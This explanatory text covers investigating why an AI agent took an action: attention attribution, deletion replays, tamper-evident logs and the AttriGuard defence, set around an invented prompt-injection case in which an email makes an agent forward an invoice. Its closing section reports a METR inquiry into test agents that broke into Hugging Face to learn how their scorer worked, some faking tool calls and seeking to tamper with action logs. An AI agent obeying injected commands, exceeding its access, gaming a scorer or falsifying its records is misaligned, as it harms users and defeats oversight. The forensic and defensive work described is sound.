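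The sample has to include calls that raised no alarm, because a successful manipulation wouldn't raise one. But a random sample is likely to miss rare cases. Suppose ten of 100,000 unflagged calls were hijacked. Testing 1,000 at random gives about a 10% chance of including any of them. If all ten are among 2,000 calls that sent a document to a new address, testing 1,000 of those at random raises the chance to 99.9%. So it makes sense to test risky calls much more often, and to add a smaller random sample in case the operator is wrong about which calls are risky.

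The test has the weaknesses of any deletion experiment. It also depends on the stored context being correct, so it doesn't help if the company has already removed the email.

### Recomputing the record from stored inputs

If someone has edited the saved attention weights, an investigator can expose the change by running the stored tokens through the model again. This check would miss misleading weights caused by the model's training or by an email the model read, because the new run would produce the same weights.

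Small numerical differences complicate the comparison. *Causal Agent Replay* notes that hosted models can vary even with deliberate randomness turned off, partly because the arithmetic depends on how many requests the server processes together. A local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed random seed replayed exactly. Exact reproduction is now feasible on some systems, although *IMMACULATE* (2026) calls it infeasible. *Vosti* (2026) describes repeatable modes in widely used serving software, including vLLM, and a way to verify that a fixed installation gives repeatable results. An investigator with different hardware may still get slightly different numbers.

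In those cases, the investigator has to allow a margin of error. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) compared recorded internal values with recomputed ones and found that the error grew with the length of the recomputation. If honest reruns change a source's share of attention by up to 0.002, a recorded share of 0.05 that comes out as 0.30 when recomputed needs an explanation. A difference of 0.001 between two sources is too small to establish which ranked first.

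The investigator also needs to know that the model being examined is the one that acted. IMMACULATE has the owner publish a cryptographic commitment to the model, a value that identifies it without revealing its parameters, so that the owner can't quietly substitute another later. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the recorded output with the predictions of a trusted copy that uses the same random seed. This method detected a model compressed to four bits per parameter almost perfectly within 300 tokens of output. A tool call may be much shorter than that, so the check would work better on the whole run. The check also gives operators a reason to log the random seed, which isn't needed to recompute attention.

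Rerunning the model can sometimes reveal a false context too. If the company deletes the stranger's email but leaves the forwarding call in the log, the model will likely assign that call a very low probability, especially the address. This would not catch someone who also rewrote the call.

### Having someone else hold the log

A common protection against later edits is a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data, which changes if the data changes. Each log entry $e_k$ gets a hash that also covers the hash of the entry before it:

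$$h_k = \text{hash}(h_{k-1},\, k,\, e_k).$$

Changing entry 340 changes $h_{340}$ and every later hash, so a simple edit breaks the chain. But as *aiAuthZ* (2026) points out, someone with enough access can rewrite the whole log and calculate a new chain that looks intact. If an outside party already holds a copy of $h_{500}$, the rewritten log won't match it. The outside party needs only the hashes and never has to see the user's emails.

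The hashes show that an entry has not changed since it was recorded, but not that it was true or that the log is complete. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, therefore recommends comparing the agent's log with records that the agent does not write. In an invented example, a firm says that a person approves every external email. The agent's log contains a user's confirmation for one email, and the mail gateway's log shows that the email was sent. But the separate server that issues permissions has no approval on record for it. If that server's log is complete, this contradicts the firm's claim.

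In the invoice case, the mail provider could also confirm that the invoice went out and supply the stranger's email as it arrived. It could not confirm that the email was in the model's context when the agent chose the forwarding tool. If a separate company hosts the model, that company receives each prompt and could keep its own hash of it. If the operator later changed the stored context, it would no longer match the hash unless the company also changed its hash. If one company runs both the agent and the model, no outsider sees the prompt, and an independent party can preserve only what that company submits.

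The law may not fill this gap. Zhao notes that Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, starting in December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. The article does not specify which records would settle a particular claim, and an ordinary email assistant may not count as high-risk.

Privacy rules can also conflict with the needs of an investigation. aiAuthZ erases the encrypted contents of old entries but keeps their hashes, so the chain stays valid and the outcome of each decision remains provable. An investigator could still prove that the agent's software had allowed the forwarding call, but if the erased contents were the only copy of the context, nobody could recompute the attention behind that call.

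## Reaching a verdict on one recorded action

Suppose the investigator in the invoice case has an intact log, the model that acted, and an attention record in which the stranger's email ranks first. The user, the company and perhaps the sender will all read the finding. The attention record suggests where to look, but the investigator has to replay the step with something changed to learn whether the email made a difference. A sensible order of work is:

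1. State which question about the action the finding will answer.
2. Use attention, and any other quick method, to nominate several sources.
3. Replay the step without each nominee, and without a control source of the same length.
4. Remove likely duplicates together.
5. Compare the results with the agent's written reasoning and the tool log.
6. Word the finding no more strongly than the tests allow.

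### Stating the question

"Why did the agent forward the invoice?" is too broad to test, because different parts of the call can have different origins. Liu and colleagues sort audit questions into four kinds, which in the invoice case would be:

- Policy basis: which rule, if any, told the agent to forward documents?
- Origin of an argument: where did the address come from?
- Spread of an error: did an earlier mistake, such as taking the sender for the user's bookkeeper, lead to the call?
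- Unsafe behaviour: which text led the agent to send a private document to an outsider?

A test on 40 agent runs measured how much the question matters by changing only the question asked about each action. Each ranking's score was one divided by the position of the labelled source, so first place scored 1 and second place 0.5. The average score was 0.67 with the original question, 0.51 with a vague one about "the source" of the action, and 0.36 with one about a different aspect of the action.

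Their method builds the question into the measurement. It writes an alternative action that leaves out the part in question, such as going ahead without this address, and presents both actions to a small open model as a choice. The gradient of the difference between the two options' scores gives each earlier token $i$ a sensitivity $a_i$. The method then favours tokens whose meaning is close to that of the question, and scores each step $j$ of the history as

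$$\sigma_j = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_j}} \sum_{i \in j} a_i\, e^{R_i/\tau},$$

where $n_j$ is the number of tokens in the step, $R_i$ is the token's closeness to the question, and $\tau$ controls how much that closeness counts.

Dividing by the square root of the length is a compromise between a total and an average, and an investigator could apply it to attention too. In the earlier example, this gives the 3,000-token newsletter a score of about 0.005 and the 60-token email about 0.015, so the email ranks first.

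The full system combines the rankings of three small models and uses a fourth model to settle disagreements. The table shows how often it picked the labelled source, compared with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a large Anthropic model that read the whole history.

| Question | Small-model system | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy basis | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Origin of an argument | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| Spread of an error | 41.6% | 22.2% |
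| Unsafe behaviour | 94.8% | 98.8% |

The best tool therefore depends on the question. In 73% of the cases where the small-model system got the origin of an argument wrong, it had picked a later mention of the same value. In one run, a shop's agent found a customer's ZIP code in an order history and used it in two updates. The system named the first update as the source instead of the tool result that had supplied the code. An investigator relying on attention patterns could easily make the same mistake, because a head that copies a value can copy it from any earlier mention. To find where the stranger's address came from, the investigator should search the log for its first appearance.

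### Nominating several sources

Testing only the top-ranked source would often miss the right one. Depending on which single small model it used, the method of Liu and colleagues ranked the labelled source first for 38% to 57% of questions and in the top five for 81% to 87%. When two reviewers checked the benchmark, at least one questioned the labelled source for 17.6% of questions, in each case because another source was also plausible.

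An attention ranking is uncertain, so it is reasonable to take about five of the top-ranked passages as candidate causes. The investigator should add the user's request, any standing instruction about sending documents, and whatever the agent's written reasoning cites, even if these received little attention.

### Replaying the step

What to remove depends on the question. To test whether the agent was following the email's request, the investigator should delete only the sentence that makes the request and leave the sender's name and address in place.

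The control should be a passage of the same length, from a similar place in the context, that has nothing to do with the invoice. Without one, the investigator cannot tell the effect of removing the request from the effect of leaving a gap in the text. Several controls are better than one. If removing each of five unrelated sentences leaves the probability of forwarding between 0.86 and 0.93, a nominated passage whose removal leaves it at 0.88 has shown no effect of its own. The investigator should choose the controls before seeing any results.

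There are two ways to run the replay. The quicker way is to measure the probability of the recorded call in the changed context, but this keeps the agent's later notes, which may still contain the deleted request. The slower way is to have the agent generate everything after the email again and count how often it forwards the invoice. Five nominees, five controls and the original context make 11 versions. The quicker way takes one forward pass per version, while the slower way takes 1,100 agent runs at 100 replays per version. The tools must be simulated, or the replays will send the invoice again.

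If several sources could each have prompted the call on their own, the investigator should also remove them all at once. A quotation of the email in the agent's notes counts as a duplicate of the email, so it should be removed along with it.

### Agentic attribution

Qian and colleagues published a replay method, agentic attribution, that first finds the step that mattered and then the sentence within it. The first stage works like the incremental method that Chen and colleagues tested on long agent runs, with each message, tool result, memory entry or note as one component. For the recorded action $a$, the likelihood gain of component $i$ is

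$$g_i = \log p(a \mid C_1,\dots,C_i) - \log p(a \mid C_1,\dots,C_{i-1}).$$

With invented numbers, the invoice case might look like this:

| Component revealed | Probability of the recorded call | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | 0.001 | – |
| Newsletter | 0.001 | 0 |
| Stranger's email | 0.40 | 6.0 |
| Agent's note, "next, send the invoice" | 0.92 | 0.8 |

The email gets most of the credit because it came before the note. Attention at the moment of the call might have been higher on the note than on the email.

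Depending on order also has drawbacks. A second email with the same request would show almost no gain, because the first had already raised the probability. The gain also doesn't distinguish text that prompted the call from text that only supplied its arguments. Before the email appears, the address isn't in the context, so the full call has almost no probability. The email would show a large gain even if the user had asked the agent to send the invoice to whoever wrote that morning. Scoring the tool's name separately from the address would reduce this problem.

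For the second stage, the method cuts the history off just after the chosen component, which prevents the agent's later notes from standing in for a deleted sentence. It then gives each sentence $s$ two scores. Drop is the leave-one-out influence score, computed with the history $C$ up to that point, and Hold is $\log p(a \mid s) - \log p(a \mid C)$. The method ranks sentences by the sum of the two, in which the term for the full history cancels:

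$$\text{Drop}(s) + \text{Hold}(s) = \log p(a \mid s) - \log p(a \mid C \setminus s).$$

The combined score therefore compares the sentence alone with everything except the sentence. This is useful for ranking, but it doesn't measure how much deleting the sentence changed the action, so a finding should report the drop separately.

One test case closely resembles the invoice case. A user asked a personal assistant to read the latest email about a project. The email told the assistant to ignore its instructions and send the user's Amazon address details to an outsider, and the assistant complied. The first stage picked out the email, and the second picked out the injected command. In another case, a financial assistant told to be extremely frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The method traced this largely to the user's earlier remark that an expensive laptop had helped them earn $800.

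Across all eight cases, the top-ranked sentence matched the human annotators' choice 94% of the time, compared with 81% for both leave-one-out and ContextCite. But the annotators marked the sentences they thought most likely to have contributed, so the result shows that the explanations are plausible. This is weaker evidence than a test of whether they are faithful.

The likelihood gain did poorly when Liu and colleagues tried it on a much larger set of actions. On three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, it ranked the labelled source first for 26%, 7% and 0.1% of questions, while leave-one-out did so for 45%, 34% and 32%. Both needed about 41 forward passes per question, compared with two forward passes and one backward pass for the gradient method. These models had not taken the actions, and neither method took the audit question as input, so the test doesn't show how well the likelihood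 gain works on the model that acted. Leave-one-out also did better in Chen and colleagues' results. An investigator can reasonably use the likelihood gain to pick candidate steps, but should test them by deletion.

### AttriGuard

AttriGuard, the defence built by He and colleagues, runs before each tool call and checks whether the agent would still make the call if outside text could inform it but not direct it. It keeps the user's task and the agent's earlier actions exactly as they were, and has another language model rewrite every tool result at one of three strengths:

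1. It turns structured data, such as a snippet that looks like a function call, into ordinary sentences.
2. It also turns direct address into reported speech, so "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report should be sent."
3. It also weakens stated reasons, so a payment "required to complete this task" becomes one that the text claims is relevant.

The agent then chooses its next action again from the rewritten history. If it uses the same tool with the same arguments, the original call goes ahead. If it uses the same tool with different arguments, a language model judges whether the original call still fits the user's task. If it doesn't use that tool, AttriGuard blocks the call.

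AttriGuard was tested on 882 attacks from the AgentDojo benchmark. Without a defence, the two most effective kinds of attack each succeeded about 33% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19% to 22% of the time on Llama-3.3-70B. With AttriGuard, no attack succeeded. When there was no attack, adding AttriGuard raised the share of tasks completed from 58% to 67% on Gemini and lowered it from 60% to 54% on Llama. In a separate test on GPT-4.1-mini, 12% of attacks succeeded with only the first level of rewriting, and none succeeded with the first two.

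Attackers who knew how AttriGuard worked did better, succeeding in four of 61 cases on Gemini and six on Llama, with up to 200 attempts per case. The other defences in the same test failed in 25% to 82% of cases. AttriGuard roughly tripled the time per task, from 11 to 32 seconds on Gemini and from 14 to 41 seconds on Llama, where it also doubled the agent's token use.

This method is useful to an investigator mainly because it removes the command but keeps the facts in the context, so a change in the agent's behaviour is more likely to come from the loss of the command. An investigator with access to the model can also measure the change in log probability directly, which AttriGuard does not do.

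AttriGuard's decisions are weaker as evidence of why an agent acted than as protection, for three reasons. First, it normally compares one original run with one replay, so ordinary variation can look like influence. This is probably why Llama completed about 20% fewer travel tasks, which needed up to 18 tool calls, with the defence on. Second, the judging model also considers whether the call fits the user's task, so its decision depends on permission as well as influence. Third, the replay keeps the agent's earlier actions, including any notes written with them. If the inbox agent wrote "next, send the invoice" while archiving another message, it might make the forwarding call again in the replay even though the idea came from the email. An investigator can avoid the first problem by running many replays, and the third by having the agent write those notes again.

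### Comparing the records and wording the finding

The tool log shows that the call ran and which arguments it used. The agent's written reasoning may mention a source that the attention ranking missed, and it sometimes conflicts with the replays. For example, the agent may have written that it was following company policy, when in the replays removing the policy changes nothing and removing the email's request stops the call. The replays are then better evidence of what influenced the call, but the finding should still mention the conflict because it shows that the stated reason was incomplete or wrong.

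Wang and colleagues point out that a tool result can influence a decision without justifying it, and that a false memory can cause an action but gives no support for it. A finding should therefore state in separate sentences what influenced the call and whether anything justified it. The table gives the strongest claim about influence that each kind of evidence allows.

| Evidence | Strongest wording |
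|---|---|
| The email received a large share of attention | The model drew on the email when it wrote the call |
| The agent's reasoning cites the email | The agent gave the email as its reason |
| Removing the request stops the call, and removing the control does not | In this context, the call depended on the request |
| Removing the request changes nothing | The agent did not need the request to make this call |
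| Removing either of two sources changes nothing, but removing both stops the call | Either source was enough |
| Rewriting the request as reported speech stops the call | The call depended on the request's form as a command |

### Two verdicts on the invoice

The numbers in this example are invented. In both versions of the case, the user asked the agent to summarise the inbox, and the stranger's email receives 38% of the attention after correction for sinks. The investigator deletes the sentence that asks for the invoice, keeps the sender's address, and has the agent regenerate everything after the email. The investigator runs 100 replays for each version of the context.

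| Context | First version: invoice forwarded | Second version: invoice forwarded |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 92 | 92 |
| Without the email's request | 4 | 91 |
| Without an unrelated sentence of equal length | 90 | 90 |

In the first version, the investigator could write:

> The call that forwarded the invoice depended on the email's request. Without that request, the agent forwarded the invoice in 4 of 100 replays, compared with 92 with the full context and 90 when we removed an unrelated sentence of the same length. The user had asked only for a summary, and we found no instruction that allowed the sender to direct the agent.

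The verdict's first two sentences are based on the replays, and the third on the user's request and the company's standing instructions. The verdict omits the 38% figure because it only helped the investigator decide what to test. It also includes no claim that the sender was an attacker, since a new bookkeeper could have sent the same email.

The second version supports a different verdict:

> The agent forwarded the invoice in 91 of 100 replays even without the email's request, and in 92 with it. The model drew on the email when it wrote the call, but we found no evidence that the request caused the call.

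With 100 replays of each, the true effect could still be a fall of up to about 9 percentage points, so "no evidence of influence" is more accurate than "no influence".

The second verdict does not identify the cause. Suppose the company's standing instructions tell the agent to send every invoice to this same address. If removing that instruction alone cuts forwarding to 5 runs in 100, the call depended on the instruction. If removing it alone leaves forwarding at 90 in 100, but removing it together with the email's request cuts forwarding to 5, either the instruction or the request would have been enough to produce the call. If forwarding stays near 90 with both removed, the investigator has not found the cause and should say so. The attention record would be the same in all three cases.

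Neither verdict shows what the agent was trying to achieve. In the first version, the investigator could apply Ward and colleagues' test by adding a line saying that the sender already has the invoice, then counting how often the agent still forwards it. A sharp fall in forwarding would suggest, but not prove, that the agent's aim was to deliver the invoice.

### How METR inferred motives

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined why they joined in. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that about 700 agents took part and that their main motive seemed to be to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, more than to steal answers.

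The inquiry relied mainly on a copy of an unauthorised message board, where the agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and raw written reasoning. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. Neither main source contained attention weights or other internal values, and the finding about motive rests on what the agents wrote and did.

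METR could not replay most of the agents because about 95% of them ran on an internal model that it could not query. OpenAI had deactivated the model and locked it away after the incident.

To determine motive, the investigators had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that had joined during the busiest hour. The reviewing agents found that 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 were interested in task solutions or other agents' transcripts, and 21 wanted to help the other agents. When they had to pick one main motive, they chose understanding the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or transcripts for about 30%. Most agents had both of these interests, so the percentages depend heavily on the requirement to pick one. METR did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

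The agents' situation supports the finding. Many of them already had a way to work out the answers to their tasks. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in an unintended way. They therefore had little to gain from more answers, while information about the scorer seemed valuable.

One coordinating agent's behaviour comes close to Ward and colleagues' test. The agent hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to its own task, and seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection. But its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget instead.

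The written reasoning is useful evidence but not proof. Many agents wanted to tamper with the record of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained faked tool calls, though all the fakes that METR found were small. The agents showed little interest in altering their reasoning, which makes it somewhat more credible. The analysis also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is a weakness because that model had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

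With access to the main model, investigators could have tested a recruiting message's influence by removing it from an agent's context and counting how often the agent still joined the attack. To test the motive, they could have given the agent a full description of the scorer first and checked whether it still joined.
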